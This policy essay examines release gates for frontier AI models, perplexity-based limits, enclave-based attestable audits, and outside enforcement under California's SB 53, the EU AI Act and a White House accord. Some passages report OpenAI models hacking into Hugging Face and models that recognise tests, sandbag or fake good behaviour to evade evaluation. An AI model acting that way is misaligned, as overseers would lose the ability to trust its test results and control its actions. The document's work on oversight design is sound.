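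SLSA's basic record, called provenance, describes where, when and how someone produced a piece of software. Signing this record creates an attestation. A separate summary confirms that the software meets a certain SLSA level but leaves out the technical details. With a similar summary for AI models, a cloud provider could check that a model had passed its biology tests without seeing the questions, which may themselves be dangerous.

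SLSA provides suggested formats for these records, so an AI company wouldn't have to invent its own. But even a flawless record of how a company built a model doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, for example whether it could help someone make a weapon. A model gate also needs signed test results.

### Building the gate

Here is one way to adapt Google's design to a frontier model:

1. When training ends, the company calculates a fingerprint of the weights and everything else that shapes the model's behavior, including the system prompt, the filters against misuse and the list of tools the model can use.
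2. A testing team that doesn't report to the product team runs the required tests on this exact package. It signs the results, the date and the fingerprint with a key that the product team can't use.
3. Several approvers read the results and sign for a particular audience, such as staff, 40 named partners or the general public. At least one approver is outside the release chain, and the chief executive can't dismiss that person.
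4. When a server tries to load the model, the gate recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signatures. It also checks that every score meets its threshold, that no result has expired and that the approvals cover this audience.
5. If everything is in order, the gate gives the server a key to decrypt the weights. If anything is missing or unreadable, the server gets no key.
6. The gate repeats the check every day while the model is running.

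Without the encryption, an engineer could bypass the gate by copying the weights to a machine that doesn't have its software. The encryption works like the credentials that Borg gives to approved programs. The gate has to block a release rather than just warn against it, since the trader at Citigroup clicked past the warnings and only automatic limits stopped most of the order.

Suppose the policy requires a model to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests in a test no more than 60 days old. The model refuses 96%, and the approvers sign. Two days before launch, the product team shortens the system prompt to make answers faster. The fingerprint changes, so the signatures no longer match and the launch has to wait for new tests. The delay will be frustrating if the change was harmless, so the policy might allow a quick set of tests for small edits to the prompt, but the company would have to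 define "small" in advance.

When a test result expires, the gate could block new customers and new features while people decide whether to withdraw the model from existing users. Automatically shutting off a model with millions of users because a test result had just expired would itself cause harm.

Emergency access can be much narrower than Google's. Google may need to run unreviewed code to end an outage, but an AI company will rarely need an untested model to solve an emergency. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, a gate with valid approvals for that version would have let it through immediately. The change to the system prompt that Sunday night would have needed an exception. Two people could sign for the exception and give a written reason. The gate could immediately notify the approver outside the release chain and end the exception after 48 hours.

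The company also has to protect the policy that contains the thresholds. As JPMorgan's experience suggests, a stricter threshold could apply immediately and a looser one only after a waiting period. Before switching the gate on, the company could check which of its past launches the policy would have blocked. The policy is probably too strict for the company to keep if it would have blocked all of them, and may be too lax if it would have blocked none.

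### Which uses the gate would cover

A model can reach people in several ways, and a gate on the public launch covers only one of them.

| Use | What the gate would check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Approval for staff use, before the model enters any internal tool | Researchers have to run the model to test it |
| Partner preview | The list of approved accounts and an end date | A partner with its own copy can run the model without the gate |
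| Fine-tuned version | A new fingerprint, a link to the original and a shorter set of tests | Short tests may miss what the extra training changed |
| New system prompt | A second person's approval and a quick test | The reviewer may approve a bad prompt |
| Published weights | Final approval before the upload | Nobody can take the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards |

Internal deployment matters most when a company keeps its best models internal for months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that a chart Anthropic published in December includes three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A gate that acted only at public launch would not yet have checked any of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* recommends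 that all developers have outsiders periodically assess the risks of internal use.

A company has to run a model to test it, so no gate can require the model to pass its tests before anyone runs it. Running a model in the test environment therefore needs separate permission, which might require isolation from the internet and working monitors instead of good scores. OpenAI's July incident happened in a test environment. A release gate would not have helped, but checking for a working monitor before each test run might have.

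A company with thousands of business customers might have thousands of fine-tuned models, which are existing models that the company or a customer has trained a little further. It can't spend weeks testing each one, but it could run a short automated test on all of them and the full set of tests on any that had changed a lot. Some harmful versions would probably get through, but the gate would at least record which original each one came from, so the company could withdraw the original and all its fine-tuned versions if it found a serious fault.

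Publishing a model's weights needs the strictest approval, because the gate has no effect after the upload. Daily checks, expiry dates and withdrawal all work only if the company runs the servers that host the model.

### What companies have said about their controls

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to use several of these components for a different purpose, its ASL-3 security, and said some of the plans were already in place. It would use frameworks such as SLSA to secure how it builds and deploys software. It would also use binary authorization on "every endpoint," which here mainly means employees' computers, so that only approved software could run on them. Access to model weights would be temporary, and employees would need a hardware security device, a written justification and a colleague's approval to get it.

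These plans would make it harder for a thief to get the weights or for malicious software to reach a laptop. The same tools could enforce a release decision, because a server can't offer a model to the public without access to its weights. But in the plans, Anthropic doesn't make that access depend on safety test results. An engineer who followed every rule and had a colleague's approval could still load a model that had failed those tests.

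Google's published policy for Borg checks how engineers wrote and built a program, and none of its standard requirements concerns a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has mentioned a "blocking" evaluation before internal use and described Control Room, which can stop research jobs. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether any of the three companies has connected its safety approvals to the system that serves its models. A company may have good security reasons to withhold the details, but it could let an outside auditor try to load an unapproved model and publish the result.

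### When a gate matters most

A gate can only stop a model that the company's tests have identified as dangerous. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies build 100 models that they ought to hold back. Their tests miss 20, which are released because nobody knows they are dangerous. The tests catch the other 80, but executives release eight of them anyway. Gates could prevent at most those eight of the 28 dangerous releases.

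A perfect gate stops those eight but not the 20 that the tests missed. Suppose the companies instead spend the money on better tests and halve the misses to 10. The tests now catch 90, and executives release nine of them anyway. Together with the 10 missed, 19 get out, one fewer than with a perfect gate.

The result changes if executives are more willing to ignore the tests.

| | Executives release 10% of caught models | Executives release 30% of caught models |
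|---|---|---|
| No gate | 28 | 44 |
| Perfect gate | 20 | 20 |
| Half as many misses, no gate | 19 | 37 |
| Perfect gate and half as many misses | 10 | 10 |

With these tests, adding the gate helps more than improving the tests if executives release more than one in nine of the models caught (about 11%), and less if they release fewer than that.

Nobody knows the real rate, because there are too few public cases to estimate it from and companies have reasons to keep quiet about overruling their own testers. The public cases include both kinds of failure, such as Microsoft's India test and OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A gate's logs would help to estimate the rate, because they would record every attempt to release a model that had failed.

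The example also assumes that a gate doesn't change how people behave before they reach it. An executive who can't ignore a failed test has more reason to argue that the model passed. If that argument succeeds for half of the eight models in the first column, 24 dangerous models are released instead of 20. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic. A gate might also make testers complacent, and if they missed 28 dangerous models instead of 20, the gate would have no benefit in the first column.

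Harmless models can fail tests too. Without a gate, a sensible executive can overrule a bad test, but a gate blocks the launch until somebody corrects the test or approves an exception. The company will tolerate this more easily once a year than at every launch.

### Judgments that software can't make

Critics of technical gates can point out that the hardest part of a release decision comes before any software is involved. For example, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, because the model did too well on most of the autonomy tests for those tests to rule out the danger.

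METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from spring 2026, examined that survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so an employee who saw a 45% chance had to choose the same answer as one who saw no chance.

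Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

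METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five participants, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It rated the small number of participants a minor issue and the wide range of the lowest answer a significant one. It still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A company can't have evidence from public use before a launch.

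A gate would have accepted a signed statement based on this survey, so it wouldn't have improved the evidence, but it could have improved the procedure. If the policy had required in advance a signed explanation for any answer other than "unlikely", the five answers would have held up the approval, and someone would have noticed that one explanation was missing. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting employees give any percentage. Either change would also give a gate a number to check.

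### One number for every company

A measurement that doesn't depend on opinions would suit a gate much better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous collection of documents. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

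Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements." No company would go past a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. The limits would apply to development, so a gate that enforced them would have to stop training runs as well as releases.

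On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's loss figures. But he objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the scores that Kaplan cited from Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that period came from something other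 than pretraining.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit by changing their training in ways that made the loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model assigns Z zero probability, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. An auditor would spot that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

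Even honest companies would get perplexity scores that are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models give the correct next word a 1 in 16 chance. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a 1 in 4 chance, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one test for all the companies.

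Kaplan's last concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

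Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think companies could game a promise to write a good safety case even more easily than a numerical one. They also think auditors could catch the worst tricks by reading the training code and data.

A gate can make gaming less rewarding by never treating a single number as proof of safety. A model that crossed the perplexity limit would be blocked, but one that stayed within it would still have to pass the other tests. Kaplan suggests tracking three more things: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants more attention on how much of the development work AI does and how well people can monitor it. These measures reflect the danger more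 directly but are harder to calculate. Kaplan's third measure overlaps heavily with Anthropic's staff survey, so it could bring back the judgments that a single number was supposed to avoid.

### Models that recognize a test

A valid signature proves that a test took place, but not that the model will behave the same way with real users. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them, and the main ways of auditing their alignment to become less reliable. If a model hid a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, as Astra could when told to, the signature would still be valid and the gate would allow the release.

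A model may fake good behavior during tests, and a company can partly compensate by adding evidence from ordinary use. Its policy might require four weeks of monitored staff use before public release, since faking good behavior is harder over thousands of real tasks than in one afternoon of tests. A 24-hour check can be too short, as Mythos Preview showed, but longer staff use also has risks.

The testing team should also be able to withdraw its signature if new evidence shows that a test result was misleading. The daily check would then find the approval missing and alert the people who can shut the model down. Google's system does something similar when it finds a program running under an outdated policy.

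### Owners who can rewrite the gate

The company that owns the gate can change it, and requiring approval from someone outside the release chain makes it harder, but not impossible, for management to override the gate. Because the company trained the model, it may still have an unencrypted copy of the weights, which it could run on a second set of servers without a gate. Doing this would take many people and leave a lot of evidence, so a gate is better at preventing a quiet exception than an open decision by the company's leaders to ignore it.

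Outsiders would be more likely to notice a violation if they could check which model was answering them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a small system that allows this. It uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer whose memory even the owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software running inside.

In the first of two stages, an auditor loads encrypted test questions into an enclave and the developer loads an encrypted model, so neither has to show its secrets to the other. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. This record goes into a public log.

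Later, another enclave serves the model to users. It calculates the model's fingerprint and shuts down if the fingerprint doesn't match the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement of which model produced it and what that model scored. This setup also prevents honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version.

The enclave doesn't check whether the score is good enough, so a model that failed badly could still answer questions, with signed proof that it had failed. A release gate would have to add a minimum score and block any model that scores below it.

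The prototype was also far too slow for a commercial service. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to fit in the enclave and ran it on 500 questions from each of three standard tests.

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.84 tokens per second | 202 tokens per second |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
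| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Most of the extra cost came from running the model on ordinary processors, because the researchers' enclaves couldn't use graphics chips. The researchers expect that a version built on secure graphics chips could cost as little as five times normal use. In 2025, such chips could not yet be combined to run a model too large for one chip, which ruled out frontier models.

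Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version is a different file that may behave differently. An enclave can sign a statement that it made the small version from the large one, but the signature doesn't prove that the two are equally safe. A well-designed gate would require tests of the version that customers use.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. The researchers suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so users can choose which result to trust. But each additional system is another place where someone could steal the model.

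A developer could still offer its model through ordinary servers that don't sign their answers. To prevent that, customers' software would have to reject unsigned answers, much as a web browser warns people about a site without a valid security certificate.

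## Enforcement from outside: California, the European Union and the White House accord

A company can change its own release gate, so the gate restrains the company's leaders only if someone outside can discover the change and impose a penalty for it. Four government measures now apply to the largest AI developers, but none requires a release gate.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Who checks | Penalty | Effect on the release system |
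|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | None, unless the company's own framework promises a gate |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess each model and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The Commission can order a model off the market |
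| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntarily give the government early access | Federal agencies | None | None |
| White House accord of September 29, 2026 | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor each company hires | None | Possible, through technical controls due in January |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use.

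The words "comply with" make a voluntary promise legally binding. If a company's framework promised that its servers would block any model that lacked two approvals, bypassing that gate could cost the company up to $1 million. A company that promised only to consider the risks would have very little to violate, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Companies can also change their rules, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change four weeks later.

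The rule on model reports is stricter. Before the law existed, Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card three weeks late, which it could not easily have done under this rule. But a company doesn't need a report when it shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Google had called that release "experimental."

Only California's attorney general can sue. The state does not appear to have announced a penalty by early December 2026, though the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex raised a possible violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million fine would be 0.002% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

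California's law did not cover the most prominent incident of its first year. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047.

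SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the deployment servers and sees someone bypass a release gate might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations to the authorities.

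If a qualifying employee shows in court that their disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Illinois's law, unlike California's, requires a yearly independent audit of whether the company complied.

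### How much the frameworks promise

An auditor in Illinois or a prosecutor in California has to work with whatever the company wrote in its safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0% (no mention of the practice) to 100% on every criterion, then calculated a weighted average. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

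Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and more than half scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk. Banks ordinarily have both, so it is hard to attribute the low scores to the novelty of AI.

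The overall scores need more caution. SaferAI deliberately set a demanding standard and graded only the text, so a careful company that wrote little would score badly. It graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But grading only the text is the right method for judging what California can enforce, because a company has no duty to continue a good practice it never wrote down.

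### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A company can show compliance by signing the code of practice, or it must find another way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

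The company still makes the first judgment, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but the Commission can now overrule it. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, officials can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix problems and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that officials can evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to it.

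This is the only one of the four measures that lets an official take a model away from customers against the company's wishes. But the official must first notice the problem, investigate and issue an order, and the company's servers can still load the model in the meantime.

Enforcement has started slowly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). No fine appears to have followed by early December. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post.

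### Thirty days of early access in Washington

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are advanced enough to be covered.

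A company could give the government a model, be told it is dangerous and release it the next day without breaking any rule. The order also forbids federal agencies from requiring a license or clearance for AI products, which rules out a federal release gate. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity. The policy gives the government time to prepare, and a month's warning of a model with strong hacking abilities could help hospitals and banks repair their software before its release.

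Even voluntary access has critics. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who worries that officials could misuse any influence over who gets the strongest models first.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 goes further into how a company runs itself. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which both serve other companies' models from their data centers, are not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

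1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also makes sure its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
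4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The four layers resemble the arrangement for financial accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, but violations of that law can lead to prison. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

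The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published five commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
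| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the controls block anything or only watch |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How high the minimum is |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a violation |

A company could include a release gate among the technical controls in its roadmap and write a minimum standard that bars servers from loading a model without signed test results. But it could also meet both deadlines with a better monitoring dashboard, because the first layer covers monitoring controls. Even perfect monitoring of a dangerous model doesn't stop a company from selling it to the public.

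The auditors also arrive a month before the standards they will presumably use. They could spend January assessing the design of the controls, but to test whether the controls work in practice, they need records from a period when the controls were running. An auditor who wanted three months of records under the new standards could not report before May 2027, and several new models may be in use by then.

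The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline. Lying about it is riskier, because California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company could be fined under that law for announcing a clean audit it had never received, but would face only embarrassment for admitting it had no auditor.

The Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the government body in charge. In October it told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization (Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers already have one that can fine or expel its members, but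 it answers to the SEC. A self-regulatory organization for AI would be much weaker without a regulator above it.

### Who counts as independent

The companies have promised to hire independent auditors without agreeing on what independent means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, calls this a critical gap. The accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow scope and publish a favorable report. Customers might then take the report as approval of the whole system.

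The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such AI audits. Strict accreditation rules would probably bring her firm business and might shut out small research groups. But anyone can check that the accord lacks the definition, and financial auditors have had stricter rules for two decades. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an outside auditor may not design the financial systems it audits, and the board's audit committee, not the chief executive, hires it.

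Such rules would be hard to apply strictly to AI because few people have the expertise. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of Ziosi's writing group has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. None of these moves is improper, but an auditor who may soon want a job at the company has a reason to be lenient.

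### Compliance reviews and embedded assessors

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an outside reviewer check each year whether a company follows its own framework. It suggests pairing a large accounting firm, for its auditing expertise, with a firm that evaluates AI models and knows what to look for.

The reviewers would turn each vague promise into yes-or-no questions. In one of the paper's examples, the company wants its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, to stay accurate after release. A reviewer would ask whether two named people are monitoring it, whether the team reviews the threats every quarter and whether the team meets after each release. Engineers could also build a release gate to check these items.

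A bad review would not necessarily delay any of the company's actions. Homewood and colleagues discuss three responses: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even their most ambitious package uses the second option, and the company could choose which findings it agrees with. Their caution is understandable, since a company can withdraw from a voluntary review, but it lets the people under pressure to launch decide whether to delay.

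A yearly review also gives staff time to put things in order beforehand. Homewood and colleagues suggest that this could be useful if a planned release triggered the review, because staff would then be on their best behavior when it matters most. They expect companies to resist because the review could delay the launch.

Embedded assessors would stay longer and see more. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside a company's offices with access similar to an employee's. There have been two short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure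 data. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Amodei and Altman have both since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings it merely disliked. Serious concerns would go to the board. As the practice matures, they would also go to a government body if nobody at the company acts.

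Charnock and colleagues mention meat production as an industry with inspectors on site. A US meat plant can't sell a carcass until a federal inspector has passed it. The proposed AI assessor would have no such power, so a company could go ahead with a launch even after a highly critical report. A company could give the assessor that power by requiring its signature at the release gate.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

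Outside enforcers depend on employees who know where to look. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor would have learned a lot from whoever wrote those warnings.

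Ten days later OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

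The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can raise a genuine safety concern and break a confidentiality rule in the same message. Frontier AI companies do have secrets worth protecting. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the researchers' colleagues may now tell evaluators less.

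SB 53 would not clearly protect an employee who spoke openly to METR. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a coworker with the power to investigate, and METR is none of these. Because the accord asks companies to bring in outside evaluators, an employee could be fired for being too open with an evaluator the company had invited.

Companies could prevent much of this by agreeing on the rules beforehand. Charnock and colleagues want a contract that covers access, confidentiality and legal protection, and they would let evaluators see anything they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. Naming the staff who may speak freely would help, as would sending disputes about what they said to the board committee rather than to their managers. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems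 they have kept from senior management. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations somewhere a reviewer can't find them.

### The case against mandatory gates

Governments could instead require a release gate by law. One objection is that regulators are too slow. Suppose 12 companies each release four models a year, and a proper review takes four people eight weeks. The reviews would take 1,536 person-weeks a year. The EU's 36 evaluators, each working 44 weeks a year, have 1,584. They would have almost no time left for updates, appeals or investigations, and a queue would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, including some that would help defenders fix their software.

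A law can also lock in the wrong test. Ziosi and colleagues write that acting early may entrench ineffective rules, but acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. A gate written into law in early 2025 would probably not have tested for sycophancy, so the GPT-4o update would have passed.

The Market Access Rule suggests a way around part of this problem, because it requires automatic blocks but lets each broker choose its limits. A similar law could require an AI company's servers to refuse any model that lacks the test results and approvals the company's own framework requires. Regulators would check this release gate and its logs instead of reviewing every model. Companies could still set weak conditions, as Citigroup set loose limits, but they couldn't quietly ignore the conditions they had set.

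Secrecy is harder to handle. To check whether a gate's conditions make sense, an inspector has to see dangerous test questions, security plans and unreleased models, and each additional person who sees them adds to the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. If the inspector keeps everything confidential, the public has to trust the inspector instead of the company. California already exempts companies' incident reports and internal risk summaries from its public records law.

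The most influential objection in Washington is that a release gate that holds back only American models could give customers, and perhaps military advantages, to a foreign competitor with weaker safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration treated AI in its 2025 plan as a race, mainly with China, and assumed that a hands-off policy would help the United States win.

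For models on sale, a government can address this by applying the rule to everyone who sells in its market, as the EU does with foreign companies. The SEC did much the same when it bound all brokers at once. But the EU can't stop a Chinese company from using a dangerous model internally or publishing the weights on a server outside Europe. How far a national gate sets domestic companies back therefore depends on how far behind their foreign rivals are and how long the gate holds a model back. A two-week delay to finish a missing test would rarely change who leads, but a year's delay might.

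California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have introduced a bill that would go beyond transparency and set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).
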